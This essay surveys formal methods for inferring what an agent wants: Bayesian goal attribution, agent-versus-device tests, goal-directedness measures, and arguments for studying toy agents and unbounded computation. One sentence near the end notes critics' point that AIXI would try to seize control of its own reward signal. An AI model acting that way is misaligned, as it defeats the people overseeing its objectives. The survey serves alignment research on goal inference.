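If only completeness fails, the agent has a partial order, a ranking that leaves some pairs of options uncompared. *Why Subagents?* shows that a set of utility functions can always represent such an order when the number of options is finite. The agent prefers one option to another when every function in the set gives it a higher utility. Economists have proved a similar result for preferences over lotteries that satisfy independence and a suitable form of continuity. In that result, lotteries are compared by their expected utility under each function.

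Two utility functions are enough to represent the preferences of the woman with the two offers. One might give carpentry 9, nursing 5 and the better-paid nursing place 6, and the other might give them 5, 9 and 10. Both rank the better-paid nursing place above the ordinary one, but the first ranks carpentry above both nursing places and the second ranks it below them. Someone who knew both functions could safely accept the extra $500 on her behalf, but could not choose between carpentry and nursing for her.

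## Formal attempts to find a system's utility function, tested in small worlds

Unlike a person, a mouse or a pattern of cells can't tell an observer what it prefers, so finding its utility function requires a procedure that starts from physical facts or recorded behaviour. Several researchers have written such procedures as formulas, most of which build on Dennett's idea that a system has goals to the extent that goals explain what it does. Each formula also needs a way to exclude objects like rocks, because even a rock maximises a utility function made to fit it.

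### A goal for every pattern of cells

In *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models*, Oesterheld (2018) wanted to state preference utilitarianism exactly for a world in which nobody has listed the agents beforehand. He used a deterministic cellular automaton as a simple stand-in for physics. His input is a "structure", any finite set of cells with their states at one time step. A glider, half a glider and an empty patch are all structures. The utility functions rank complete histories of the grid.

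To find out how much a utility function u matters to a structure, Oesterheld uses Bayes' theorem:

P(u | structure) = P(structure | u) × P(u) / P(structure)

The likelihood, P(structure | u), is the probability that someone who wanted to maximise u, and could fill in these cells at this time step however they liked, would choose exactly this structure. Oesterheld suggests a simplicity prior for P(u). The denominator makes the posterior probabilities of all utility functions add up to one.

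For example, a 3 × 3 box can hold 2⁹ = 512 patterns, including a glider. Suppose the first candidate goal is for entropy (roughly, disorder) to increase. Almost every pattern achieves this, so someone with this goal would have no reason to prefer the glider, and the goal's likelihood is about 1/512. Suppose the second candidate goal is for a particular distant cell to be alive at step 100, and only four patterns, including the glider, achieve it. Its likelihood is 1/4, which is 128 times as high. If the second goal takes five more bits to describe, its prior is 1/32 as high, so it ends up four times as probable as the first.

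Oesterheld makes the same point with entropy. Entropy increases with or without a given structure, so the increase is no evidence that the structure aims at it. Increasing entropy is therefore not the goal of the rock on the beach. The utility function tailored to the rock has a high likelihood, but its description is so long that its prior is tiny.

Oesterheld defines a structure's welfare as the average of all utility functions, weighted by their probabilities for that structure, and adds this up over every structure at every time step. The probabilities add up to one for every structure, so even an empty patch gets some utility functions. He intends meaningless structures to get constant ones, which give every history the same value and so don't affect which history is best. Because he includes every structure, he doesn't have to decide where an agent ends. The glider, the box around it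 and the glider with its neighbouring cells all count separately. But an animal might enter the sum many times, once for each set of cells that contains enough of it.

Whether an empty patch gets a constant utility function depends on how an indifferent agent would choose, which the formula doesn't specify. If such an agent filled in a patch of 10,000 cells at random, it would leave them all dead with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰. An agent that wanted exactly these cells to be dead at this step would certainly choose the empty patch. If this goal takes 200 more bits to describe than a constant function, it comes out 2⁹⁸⁰⁰ times as probable, so the formula would assign the patch the goal of being empty. But if the indifferent agent tended to choose simple patterns, the constant function could be more probable. Oesterheld accepts that the prior is ultimately subjective and that the likelihood depends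 on what the hypothesis is supposed to express. He also notes that the likelihood requires a definition of rational choice, on which decision theorists disagree.

Bayes' theorem normally applies to hypotheses that are true or false, such as whether a patient has a certain disease. Oesterheld admits that a purely physical world contains only the structure, with no "true intentions" for a hypothesis to be right or wrong about. The person who fills in the cells is a fiction that gives the probabilities a meaning. Someone who agrees with Dennett can accept this, but a realist about desires can't. Without true intentions, no discovery about a structure could show that an observer had used the wrong prior.

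Nobody could carry out this calculation for a real animal, and Oesterheld presents it only as a first step. The total also depends on the arbitrary scale of each utility function, since doubling a function's values doubles its weight in the sum.

### Goals against reflexes

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, asked a narrower question that a computer can answer. They start with a system that someone has already separated from its surroundings, and a record of its inputs and outputs. A "device" explanation describes the outputs as direct responses to the inputs. An "agent" explanation describes them as steps towards a goal. If each kind of explanation is equally likely at the outset, then

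P(agent | record) = G / (G + D)

where G is the average probability that the goals under consideration give to the outputs, and D is the average probability that the response rules give to them.

An agent in this sense doesn't have to think ahead. Orseau and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo's policy network, which can play Go at a high level without searching through future moves. A full description of how it responds would be a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, but it can be described briefly as wanting to win at Go.

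They tested the formula on a triangle that moves around a small grid with walls and four balloons: red, green, blue and magenta. Treated as a device, the triangle responds only to its last move and to what is in the cell in front of it. This gives 24 possible situations and 4²⁴, or nearly 300 trillion, possible sets of reflexes. Treated as an agent, it knows the map and wants to reach one of the balloons. It usually makes one of the best moves towards that balloon, but with some unknown probability it makes a different one.

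Both explanations leave some details open, which lowers the probability they give to any particular behaviour. The first time the triangle is in a given situation, the device explanation gives each of the four moves a probability of 1/4. If the triangle keeps responding in the same way, the probability of that response rises to 2/5, then 3/6, then 4/7. The probability of that response six times in a row is 1/84. Under the agent explanation, suppose the triangle makes twenty moves, each the only best move towards the red balloon. Averaged over all possible error rates, this has a probability of 1/21. But the triangle could have wanted any of the four balloons, which lowers the probability to about 1/84. Twenty perfect moves towards a balloon are therefore about as probable under the agent explanation as six repetitions of one response are under the device explanation.

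Orseau and colleagues report each result as a negative log likelihood, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability. Lower numbers are better, and a difference of 1 means the explanation with the lower number makes the behaviour about 2.7 times as probable as the other does.

| Behaviour | As a device | As an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Moving in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 |
| Turning whenever it meets a wall | 20.09 | 45.55 |
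| Going straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 |
| Taking a roundabout route to the blue balloon | 83.53 | 72.04 |
| Heading for one balloon, then for another | 64.49 | 30.30 |
| Moving at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 |

For the triangle that goes straight to the magenta balloon, the difference of 6.85 means the odds are about 940 to 1 that it is an agent. For the triangle that moves in circles, the odds are nearly 300 million to 1 that it is a device. The triangle on the roundabout route takes 66 steps when 36 would be enough, but it still counts as an agent because simple reflexes would be unlikely to get it to the blue balloon at all.

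The result for the triangle that changes direction depends on whether the observer allows agents to switch goals. The 30.30 in the table comes from a version in which an agent can switch, with probability 1/(t + 1) at step t. If agents must keep the same goal throughout, the agent score is 92.14, much worse than the device score of 64.49, and the observer classifies the same triangle as a device.

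The formula gives a 92% probability that the random triangle is a device. But treating each move as a roll of a fair four-sided die gives a sequence of 100 moves a score of 100 × ln 4, or about 138.6, which is better than explaining the moves by either reflexes or goals. The formula assumes that one of those two explanations must be right, so the 92% means only that reflexes explain the moves slightly less badly than goals do.

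The observer considered only four goals, and avoiding walls wasn't one of them. This limitation matters most for the triangle that turns at walls. Orseau and colleagues recognise that we might be tempted to say it wants to avoid walls, but think the temptation disappears once we describe the simple reflex. The score of 45.55 measures how badly a desire for balloons explains the triangle's path, and a longer list of goals could have given a different result.

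In principle, the lists could include every computable response rule and every computable utility function, weighted by simplicity. But as with the simplicity test for the mouse and the rock, the device explanation could then never be much worse than the agent explanation. Orseau and colleagues suggest giving slow programs less weight, but then the agent explanation might always win, because its planning time isn't penalized. To compensate, they suggest counting the length of a goal twice, so that a goal of n bits has a weight of 2⁻²ⁿ instead of 2⁻ⁿ. That may give sensible results, but nothing about the system being judged justifies the factor of two.

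### Reading beliefs from internal states

Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, use a system's internal workings as well as its behaviour. A POMDP (partially observable Markov decision process) is a planning problem in which the agent can't see the state of the world directly and has to infer it from its inputs. They start with a machine for which the observer knows the internal states, how each input changes the state, and what the machine outputs in each state.

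The observer then imagines a world with hidden states and rewards, and assigns a belief about that world to each state of the machine. The interpretation is consistent if it meets two conditions:

- When an input moves the machine from state m to state m′, the belief assigned to m′ is what Bayes' rule gives for someone who held the belief assigned to m and then received that input.
- In each state, the machine's output is the best action for the belief assigned to that state.

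Suppose a piece of cheese is to a robot's left or right, and each sniff points to the correct side three times out of four. The robot's counter goes up by one when a sniff points right and down by one when a sniff points left. The robot faces right if the counter is above zero, and left otherwise. We can interpret a count of c as odds of 3ᶜ to 1 that the cheese is on the right. A sniff that points right multiplies the odds by three, as Bayes' rule requires. If the robot gets a reward of 1 for each step it faces the cheese, facing the more probable side is optimal, so both conditions hold.

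If the counter stopped at 2, this interpretation would fail. A third sniff to the right should raise the odds from 9:1 to 27:1, but the counter wouldn't move. Biehl and Virgo's definition requires exact Bayesian updating, which excludes approximate reasoning. They say they made such assumptions for precision, not because the assumptions are realistic for living things.

Biehl and Virgo's example is a machine whose internal state is a number between 0 and 1, which they interpret as the probability that a hidden state is 1 rather than 2. If the number is 0 and the machine receives input 1, the number changes to 0.25. This matches Bayes' rule. In the imagined world, the hidden state has an even chance of being 1 before the input is taken into account, and input 1 has a probability of 1/5 if the hidden state is 1 and 3/5 if it is 2, which gives 0.1/(0.1 + 0.3) = 0.25. The machine's outputs follow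 a solution to this planning problem published in 1978, with one action when the number is below 0.1188 and the other when it is above. The example shows that such machines exist, but this one was built to solve a known planning problem, whereas an observer who finds an unfamiliar machine has to work out the problem from the machine.

An observer who does this may find several consistent interpretations. The robot with the counter could believe that sniffs point to the wrong side three times out of four, and get its reward for facing away from the cheese. When the counter is high, it would then believe that the cheese is probably on the left, and face right to avoid it. The counter and the movements are the same as before, and both conditions still hold. Checking where the cheese really is doesn't rule this out, because Biehl and Virgo require the beliefs to be consistent but not correct.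 So Armstrong and Mindermann's reversed pair is still possible even when we know everything about the robot's internal workings.

In a 2025 follow-up, McGregor and colleagues leave out the machine's internal states, which gives every system at least one permissible interpretation. They also show that how a system updates its beliefs is partly up to the observer. For any interpretation whose beliefs update as if every past step had failed, there is another that gives every policy the same chance of success and updates by the ordinary form of Bayes' rule. They see the abundance of interpretations as a strength because it reflects their view that taking the intentional stance is a choice. But it is a problem for someone who has to decide what would be good for a mouse.

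### How much a goal helps us predict

The rock's utility function is trivial because it ranks the rock's own behaviour. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) excludes such functions by having the observer choose what the utility function may depend on. For example, the observer can let it depend on whether a mouse gets the cheese, but not on the mouse's own movements. The paper then measures how well a utility function of this kind predicts those movements.

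Suppose a mouse starts in the middle of a small grid, sees a piece of cheese on its left or right, and goes towards it 80% of the time. The candidate utility function is 1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. The observer considers every average utility the mouse could achieve, from always missing the cheese to always getting it. For each one, the observer finds the policy that achieves it while being as random as possible in every other respect. With a single decision, these are the Boltzmann-rational policies. The score is

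MEG(π) = max over q of E[ Σ ( log q(action | situation) − log(1/n) ) ]

Here π is the mouse's actual policy, q is one of the policies the observer found, and n is the number of available actions. The sum runs over the mouse's decisions, and E is the average over what the mouse actually does. MEG stands for "maximum entropy goal-directedness".

The best q also gives an 80% probability to going towards the cheese. Its average log probability is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50. Guessing at random gives ln(1/2) = −0.69, and the mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a single choice between two actions.

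A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69. MacDermott and colleagues defend this by arguing that consistently missing the cheese is no more likely to be an accident than consistently getting it. They add that a minus sign could mark such cases. Without the sign, the score shows that the cheese matters to the mouse but not whether the mouse likes it.

A rock whose only option is to lie still scores zero for every goal, because there is nothing to predict. But if an observer assumed that the rock could have rolled away, the rock would get the highest possible score for the goal of staying where it is. The observer therefore has to know what a system could have done, as well as what the utility function may rank.

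The occupant who goes round three rooms in the same order shows how much the second choice matters. Suppose the utility function is a sum of rewards for being in each room. Every room is one step from every other, so any such reward predicts the same mixture of next moves wherever the occupant is. Over whole laps, the occupant enters each room equally often, so no fixed mixture predicts its moves better than guessing at random. The score is zero, although we know exactly where the occupant will go next. If the utility function may rank the occupant's own moves instead, the score is the maximum, as MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge it is for every deterministic policy scored on its own actions. They also warn that the score can be misleadingly low if the observer leaves out what the system really cares about.

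They tried the measure in CliffWorld, a grid of four rows and ten columns. The agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right while avoiding a cliff along the top row. On 30% of moves, wind pushes it one square further up than it intended. The goal is worth 10, the cliff squares −10 and all other squares −1. As they made the agent choose badly more often, its score on the measure fell towards zero. This happened both when they used the environment's own reward function and when they searched for the best-fitting utility function with a small neural network.

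A second experiment made the task easier by enlarging the goal from one square to two, three and then four, and gave the agent an optimal policy each time. The score for the true reward function fell, because more policies do well when the task is easy, so success is weaker evidence that the agent was trying to reach the goal. But the score for the best-fitting utility function stayed high. The agent always went to the nearest goal squares, so a function that rewarded only those squares predicted its movements better than the true one.

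This is the experiment's most useful result for anyone hoping to infer utility functions from behaviour. The researchers knew the true reward and the agent was optimal for it, yet the function that best predicted the agent was narrower than that reward. If someone blocked off the nearest squares, an observer relying on that function would conclude that the agent had lost what it wanted, even though another goal square would have been just as good.

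MacDermott and colleagues also prove that their measure cannot always separate what an agent wants for its own sake from what it wants as a means. If a mouse's moves affect whether it eats only by changing where it ends up, its score for final position is at least as high as its score for eating. They present this as an advantage, because an observer can find evidence of long-term goals without looking far into the future. But a higher score for position doesn't show that the mouse values the position for its own sake.

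The observer must be able to run different policies in the environment to do the calculation, so a record of behaviour isn't enough. The score also depends on which situations the system encounters, so two policies that differ only in their first move can get very different scores if that move leads them to different parts of the world. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that future work might separate true goals from misleading ones by changing the environment and checking which goals still predict the behaviour.

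### Many possible rewards, or one short description

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, wanted a measure that is easier to compute, and they didn't try to identify a particular goal. In their simplest version, they compare two ways of generating a policy. One is to choose a reward function at random and find a policy that is optimal for it. The other is to choose an action at random for each state. The score of a policy is

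G(π) = P(π | random reward) / P(π | random actions)

In the corridor with two exits, the agent has two possible moves in each of the three middle cells, so there are eight policies, and choosing actions at random gives each a probability of 1/8. Suppose the rewards at the two exits are random numbers between −1 and 1, and the discount factor is 0.9. Going right from every cell is then optimal for about 35% of reward functions, so this policy has a score of 2.8. Going right from cells 1 and 3 but left from cell 2 has a score of 0. It is never optimal, because an agent that starts in cell 1 or 2 would move back and forth between them even when the right exit was worth reaching.

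The impatient agent goes left from cell 1 and right from the other two. This is optimal only if the right exit is worth slightly more than the left one, which happens for about 2.4% of reward functions. The agent therefore scores 0.19, well below the average random policy's score of 1, although its designer built it as a perfect maximiser. With the correct discount factor of 0.5, its score rises to 0.75, still below 1. An agent can thus score low because its goal is unusual, not because it has no goal.

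For larger environments, Xu and Rivera estimate the ratio by training a classifier to predict a policy's origin. If the classifier gives a probability p that the policy came from a reward function, and the two origins were equally likely beforehand, then G is p/(1 − p). They tried this on 10,000 random environments with ten states and four actions, in which every state had an action that kept the agent there. The most useful clue was whether the policy used that action. Policies that came from reward functions did so less often and tended to pass through states with more ways out.

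Xu and Rivera also tried a version that favours simple goals by giving rewards to only a few states or moves. In the random environments, their classifiers couldn't reliably tell policies for these sparse rewards from policies for ordinary ones. In another test, they took policies trained on a game in which a taxi has to deliver passengers, and changed 70 to 80 actions at random so that the taxi got stuck in loops. The classifiers gave these damaged policies about the same scores as the originals. Xu and Rivera count this test as a failure and describe their results on the taxi game as inconclusive.

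The AI alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy has proposed a measure that compares the length of a goal with the length of the policy needed to achieve it. As Xu and Rivera give it, the formula is

g(π) = max over u and M of [ min K(π′) − K(u, M) ]

K is the length of the shortest program that describes something, u is the utility function, and M is a computer language that determines the agent's initial beliefs through a simplicity prior. The minimum is over all policies π′ that achieve at least as much expected utility as π, given those beliefs. (Strictly, the maximum is a supremum, because there may be no pair that reaches it.) A policy scores highly if some goal has a short description but only long programs can achieve it as well as the policy does.

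This excludes the trivial utility functions. A function that rewards the system for doing exactly what it does has to contain a description of the policy, so it is about as long as the policy and the difference is close to zero. At the other extreme, AIXI has an infinite score because no computable policy does as well.

The formula ignores how long a program takes to run, which can produce odd results. Suppose the rules of chess and the goal of winning take 2,000 bits to describe, and a grandmaster's skill, written out directly, takes 50,000. A program that searches every possible continuation to the end of the game plays perfectly and might take only 3,000 bits, although it would never finish in practice. The score for this goal is therefore at most 1,000, not the 48,000 that the direct description would give. A commenter on *the learning theoretic agenda status 2023*, Kosoy's overview of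 her research programme, raises this kind of problem, suggesting that some very agentic programs might get low scores because explicit optimisation algorithms are short, but says that the argument isn't a proof.

Xu and Rivera point out that computing Kosoy's measure would require searching through all utility functions and all suitable languages. Their measure avoids that search but does not identify the goal.

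### What each proposal takes as given

The proposals differ in how much an observer has to know before using them, and in what the observer has to choose.

| Proposal | What the observer knows | What the observer chooses | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oesterheld | The states of some cells and the rules of the grid | A prior, and a definition of rational choice | A probability for each utility function |
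| Orseau and colleagues | The system's inputs and outputs, and the map | Lists of goals and reflexes | The probability that the system is an agent, and of each goal |
| Biehl and Virgo | The machine's internal workings | An imagined world, its rewards and a meaning for each internal state | Whether the interpretation is consistent |
| MacDermott and colleagues | The system's behaviour, with access to its environment | The decisions, and what the utility function may rank | A score, and the best-fitting utility function |
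| Xu and Rivera | The policy and the environment | How to generate policies for comparison | A score, but no goal |
| Kosoy | The policy | A language for measuring length | A score, with a goal and beliefs that come close to it |

Only Oesterheld's proposal could be applied to a cubic metre of meadow without someone first identifying the mouse in it as the agent. The others need a system with inputs and outputs, or at least a list of its decisions.

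The experiments also provide little evidence about whether the methods find the right goal. In the balloon experiment, the experimenters chose the triangle's moves, so there was no utility function inside it for the method to find. Xu and Rivera's score doesn't identify a goal. In CliffWorld, the clearest case in which researchers could compare the best-fitting utility function with the true one, the two were different.

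The proposals also treat false beliefs very differently. In the original corridor, the misinformed agent goes left from every cell because it thinks the right exit is locked. The balloon experiment and MacDermott and colleagues' measure both calculate the best actions from the real layout, so the same approach would make this agent look as if it wants the crumb. Biehl and Virgo's definition allows either interpretation. Kosoy's measure ranks them by how well each combination of goal and beliefs accounts for the policy relative to its length. But "wants the crumb" and "wants the cheese but thinks the door is locked" may differ by only a few dozen bits, so a change of language could reverse their ranking.

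## The case for starting with toy agents, and the objections

The corridor agent's designer wrote down its utilities, so we can check a claim about what the agent wants against them. Nobody has such a list for a mouse. Many researchers conclude that we should learn to find the utility functions of simple agents before we try animals, people or trained networks. They have several arguments for this order, which depend on different premises.

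### Marking an attribution method

The simplest argument for starting with toy agents is that the experimenter knows the agent's utility function. The experimenter can show an attribution method the agent's behaviour or program, withhold the utility function, and compare the method's answer with the true one. In CliffWorld, researchers could tell that the best-fitting utility function was narrower than the true one only because they had written the true one.

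This argument assumes that the numbers in the program are what the agent wants. It also assumes that the method gets no more help with a toy agent than it would with a mouse, which is often false. In the balloon experiment, for example, the observer had a map and a list of four possible goals. A method that does well with this much help may do badly without it.

Toy agents can also test general definitions. A definition of what it is to have a certain utility function must be right about every system, including toy agents, so one clear mistake about a toy agent refutes it. Krakovna and Kumar found such a mistake in their early definition of an optimising system, which would have counted every finite pattern in the Game of Life as one.

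Success in a toy world proves much less, because a rule that passes any number of tests may still fail for the next agent. For example, the rule "an agent wants whatever it walks towards" gives the right answer for the original corridor agent but fails for the misinformed agent, which walks to the crumb because it thinks the cheese is behind a locked door.

A method's failure on a toy agent counts against it only if the method was supposed to cover that agent. If its inventor offers it only for people, a mistake about gliders doesn't refute it. Everybody also has to recognise the mistake as one. Someone who believes that thermostats have desires won't give up a definition because it attributes a desire to a thermostat.

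Toy worlds also let researchers add difficulties one at a time. Starting from the corridor, a designer could:

- hide the cell numbers, so that the agent has to act on partial observation;
- make the agent press the wrong button on one move in ten;
- limit it to looking two steps ahead;
- build it out of cells in the Game of Life, so that it has no ready-made boundary.

If a method works when the cell numbers are hidden but fails when the agent makes errors, its inventor knows what to fix. With a mouse, all of these difficulties come at once, and any of them could cause a wrong answer.

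Some of these difficulties can't be separated, although the argument assumes they can. An observer who knows either the pessimist's beliefs or its desires can work out the other from its choices in the corridor, but an observer who knows neither can't work out either. One method could therefore pass a test with unknown beliefs and another a test with unknown desires, yet no combination of the two would work when both were unknown. Testing one difficulty at a time is a good way to find errors, but combinations of difficulties also need to be tested.

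### A microprocessor and three video games

Neuroscience provides the best illustration of why an answer key is useful, although the example concerns mechanisms rather than desires. *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) applied standard methods for studying brains to a simulated MOS 6502, the chip that ran the Apple I and the Commodore 64. Engineers understand this chip completely. It repeatedly fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and then either changes the numbers in its registers, which are small internal stores, or exchanges data with the outside.

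Another team had already removed the casing from a nearly identical chip, photographed the silicon under a microscope and worked out how its 3,510 transistors connect. With this wiring diagram, Jonas and Kording could simulate the voltage on every wire and disable any transistor. They treated three games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as the chip's behaviours. They simulated only the start of each game, with nobody playing.

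| Method | Finding | What engineers know |
|---|---|---|
| Group transistors by their connections | Several "types" of transistor | There is only one physical type |
| Disable one transistor at a time | Some transistors are necessary for one game only | Transistors carry out simple functions, such as parts of an addition, and none is specific to a game |
| Compare each transistor's activity with the brightness of the latest pixel | A few transistors respond strongly to brightness | The five examples shown have no direct role in setting it |
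| Average the activity in each region | Rhythms that differ between regions, much as in brains | The rhythms are by-products of the computation |
| Test whether activity in one region helps to predict activity in another | The registers affect the accumulator, but in *Pitfall* the accumulator doesn't affect the registers | Each affects the other |
| Summarise all the activity as six patterns | Some patterns follow the chip's clock, and one follows its switching between reading and writing | These signals are real, but reveal little about how the chip computes |

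The test with disabled transistors shows how easily a careful experiment can mislead. Disabling any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games from starting, and disabling any one of another 1,565 made no difference. Some of the rest stopped only one game when disabled, so a researcher without the wiring diagram might have concluded that one of these transistors was specific to *Donkey Kong*. The experiment does show that the game won't start without that transistor, but other programs that nobody tested might also need it.

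Most of the findings looked like ordinary results about brains, and nothing in the data showed that they were unhelpful. Jonas and Kording could recognise the problem because they knew what a good explanation of the chip would contain. Someone looking for desires in a mouse's brain could easily get similarly unhelpful results without knowing it. If the mouse stops going to the cheese after an injury to one small area, it may have lost its desire for cheese, its sense of smell or its ability to turn left.

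Jonas and Kording acknowledge that a brain is not a processor. The games were also a hard test because each uses many of the chip's functions at once. Jonas and Kording suggest that disabling transistors might have revealed more if the chip had repeated a single arithmetic operation. Stanford University's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* adds that nobody knows whether the brain has modules within modules, as the chip does. If it doesn't, these methods missed a structure in the chip that a brain doesn't have. Still, Jonas and Kording ask why anyone should expect methods that can't explain a simple processor to explain a brain, and defenders of the methods need to answer that question.

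### Building is easier than analysing

The neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg gave a different reason to start with simple machines. His book *Vehicles* (1984) describes imaginary carts, beginning with one that has a single sensor connected to a single motor. A slightly later cart has a light sensor on each side at the front and a motor for each of its two back wheels. Suppose each sensor drives the wheel on the opposite side, and a lamp is ahead to the left. The left sensor receives more light, so the right wheel turns faster and the cart turns left, towards the lamp. Both wheels speed up as the cart gets closer, and it hits the lamp at speed. If each sensor drives the wheel on its own side instead, the cart turns away from the lamp and slows down once it is in the dark.

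Braitenberg calls the first cart aggressive and the second a coward. Later vehicles have memory, foresight and eventually optimism. In *Hume on Wheels, or, One Must Imagine Frankenstein Happy*, a review of the book, Shalizi explains that Braitenberg adds parts until it becomes irresistible to describe the vehicles in terms of mental states.

*Braitenberg Vehicles*, a hobbyist's page, explains Braitenberg's "law of uphill analysis and downhill invention" as the claim that guessing a machine's structure from its behaviour is much harder than creating a structure that produces the behaviour. A builder needs only one mechanism that works, but an analyst has to determine which of many possible mechanisms the machine uses. The coin-collecting robots illustrated this difficulty. Someone who has built both robots knows from the start that they can't be told apart by their behaviour, but someone who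 has only watched one may never think of the other design.

This is a good reason to expect faster progress from building, but the builder learns only how a behaviour could arise. Shalizi takes the law to suggest that nature's way of producing the behaviour may not be impossibly complicated either, but a moth that flies at lamps may still work quite differently from the cart. Building a machine is also not always enough to understand it. According to a course page from Brown University, it can be quite hard to explain how a machine produces its behaviour in a complex environment, even with its complete wiring diagram.

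The vehicles also make the answer key hard to write. Braitenberg writes that "there is nothing in these vehicles that we have not put in ourselves" (quoted in the University of Sussex's teaching notes). He gave the aggressive cart two sensors, two motors and two wires, but no number for how much it values a broken lamp. So we know everything about the cart and still don't know whether an attribution function should return a hatred of lamps or "none".

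### Solving the problem with unlimited computing power

We can make a problem easier by simplifying the agent, or by supposing that the computer is as large as we like. The usual example of the second approach is chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued, correctly, that a person was hiding inside a famous chess-playing machine. He also argued that no machine could ever play chess, because each step of a calculation follows necessarily from the one before, and chess moves do not.

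In 1950 the mathematician Claude Shannon described how a machine could play chess perfectly. It would examine every legal move, every reply and so on to the end of every possible game, then work backwards to find the best move. Because a chess game is a draw after 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, this search would eventually finish, though no real computer could complete it. It took another 47 years and several new ideas before the computer Deep Blue beat the world champion. But Yudkowsky's *Unbounded analysis* argues that Edgar Allan Poe couldn't have started on a practical program, because he didn't know what work it had to do.

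The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Soares worked, built a research programme on this idea. Soares explained in an essay (MIRI, 2015) that the institute chose problems by asking what it would still be unable to solve if the challenge were far simpler. He imagines a computer the size of Jupiter whose goal is to make as much diamond as possible, where diamond means carbon atoms that each bond to four others. If an indestructible box supplied scores, we would know to program a limited version of AIXI, which would consider every hypothesis about the box up to some length.

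Diamond is a harder goal than a score because the computer has to identify diamond within its own model of the world. AIXI's hypotheses are programs that predict inputs, and nothing in them has to correspond to a carbon atom. Soares wrote that nobody knew how to build models that a machine could search for diamond, especially if the machine's model of physics might change from one based on atoms to one based on protons and electrons. De Blanc calls this kind of change an ontological crisis.

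Finding a mouse's desires seems to be a similar problem. If we gave the Jupiter-sized computer the position and motion of every particle in the cubic metre of meadow, we still couldn't tell it what to calculate. The argument for working on the unlimited case first goes like this:

1. Any program that solves a problem on a real computer would also solve it on an unlimited one.
2. So if we can't specify any program that would solve it on an unlimited computer, we can't specify one for a real computer either.
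3. In that case, what we lack is an understanding of the problem, and a faster computer wouldn't help.
4. It is easiest to gain that understanding where we don't have to worry about speed.

The first two steps are sound, but programmers can get a working program without being able to specify it in advance, by training a neural network on examples. Similarly, small children can tell that someone wants a biscuit without having a theory of desire. A practical method of recognising desires could therefore exist before anyone understood why it worked.

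Soares replies that such a method may not be trustworthy. He describes a 2002 experiment in which the researchers Bird and Layzell used an automatic search to design a circuit that oscillates. One of the resulting circuits used the tracks on the circuit board as a radio aerial and amplified a signal from a nearby computer, without using the capacitors a human engineer would have relied on. Similarly, a network that learned from examples to report desires might have learned to detect something that was only correlated with desire in those examples. This reply is strong where mistakes are serious and hard to notice, but weaker where we can check the answers and try again.

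As evidence that the approach works, *MIRI's Approach* cites Alan Turing and Alonzo Church, who developed a theory of computation before there were computers, and Andrey Kolmogorov, who put probability on a firm foundation. But these are all successes, and to judge the approach we would also need to know how many similar efforts failed. Yudkowsky and Soares later came to think that their own alignment research had failed.

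*Unbounded analysis* warns of two mistakes. One is to simplify away the confusing part. Suppose we want to know how an agent could trust a successor it builds. The problem becomes trivial if we let the agent simulate the successor exactly, but the agent then has to be larger than its successor, so this teaches us nothing about how it could trust an equal. The other mistake is to put everything confusing into an unexplained term. For example, we might say that an agent maximises its expected reward plus "the value of any effects on its own hardware", without saying how to calculate that value.

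Attempts to infer a person's desires from her behaviour can fail in two ways. One is to assume that she is perfectly rational, which ignores the irrationality that makes people hard to interpret. The other is to describe her behaviour as the best way to satisfy her desires, plus some bias, without specifying the bias. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that the behaviour is then compatible with any desires.

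Another disadvantage of a program for an unlimited computer is that nobody can run it, so errors that a test would have exposed can go unnoticed. But an exact specification makes an idea easier to criticise. When critics pointed out that AIXI would try to take control of its own reward signal, nobody could reply that they had misread the specification.

### Armstrong's robot

Stuart Armstrong has gone further than most people in carrying out a whole proposal for finding preferences on a single toy agent. He proposed in 2019 that a machine could collect a person's many small, conflicting preferences and combine them into one utility function. His *Full toy model for preference learning* (2019) tries this on a robot that sorts blue eggs ("bleggs") from red cubes ("rubes").

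The robot works in a room with four bins and a conveyor belt for a thousand time steps. The belt carries objects one square to the right each step and eventually out of the room. The robot can move, pick up one small object at a time and put it down, and it crushes any object it walks over. Armstrong imagines that sloppy training has left it with many partial preferences. It would rather have a rube in the rube bin than in the blegg bin or on the floor, and rather have it on the floor than in the blegg bin or on the belt. It dislikes seeing any object move to the right. It has similar but weaker preferences about bleggs. The strength of each preference varies with the wording of the question, so each has an average weight and a standard deviation.

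These preferences aren't quite consistent. Suppose, with made-up weights, that the robot rates a rube in the rube bin 6 better than in the blegg bin and 5 better than on the floor, and rates the floor 4 better than the blegg bin. Adding the two floor comparisons gives a difference of 5 + 4 = 9 between the bins, but the direct comparison gives 6. Armstrong finds a compromise with a formula he calls energy-minimising. If we set the floor at 0 and minimise the sum of the squared errors, the rube bin gets 4 and the blegg bin gets −3. The difference between the bins is then 7, and each of the three comparisons is off by 1.

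An earlier version of the method just added up the preferences according to their weights. Armstrong gave it up because, as he shows in *Toy model piece 5 combining partial preferences*, it could assign two options the same utility even though the only direct comparison between them ranked one higher.

The new formula also had a surprising result, which was to value a blegg at the left end of the belt above one on the floor, although none of the robot's preferences support this. The robot's preference between the belt and the floor was already weak for rubes, and it disappears for bleggs. The method gives unrelated categories the same average value. If each step to the right lowers the value by 1, the four positions on the belt get values of 1.5, 0.5, −0.5 and −1.5, while every place on the floor gets 0. Armstrong remarks that the common-sense values would start at zero and go down.

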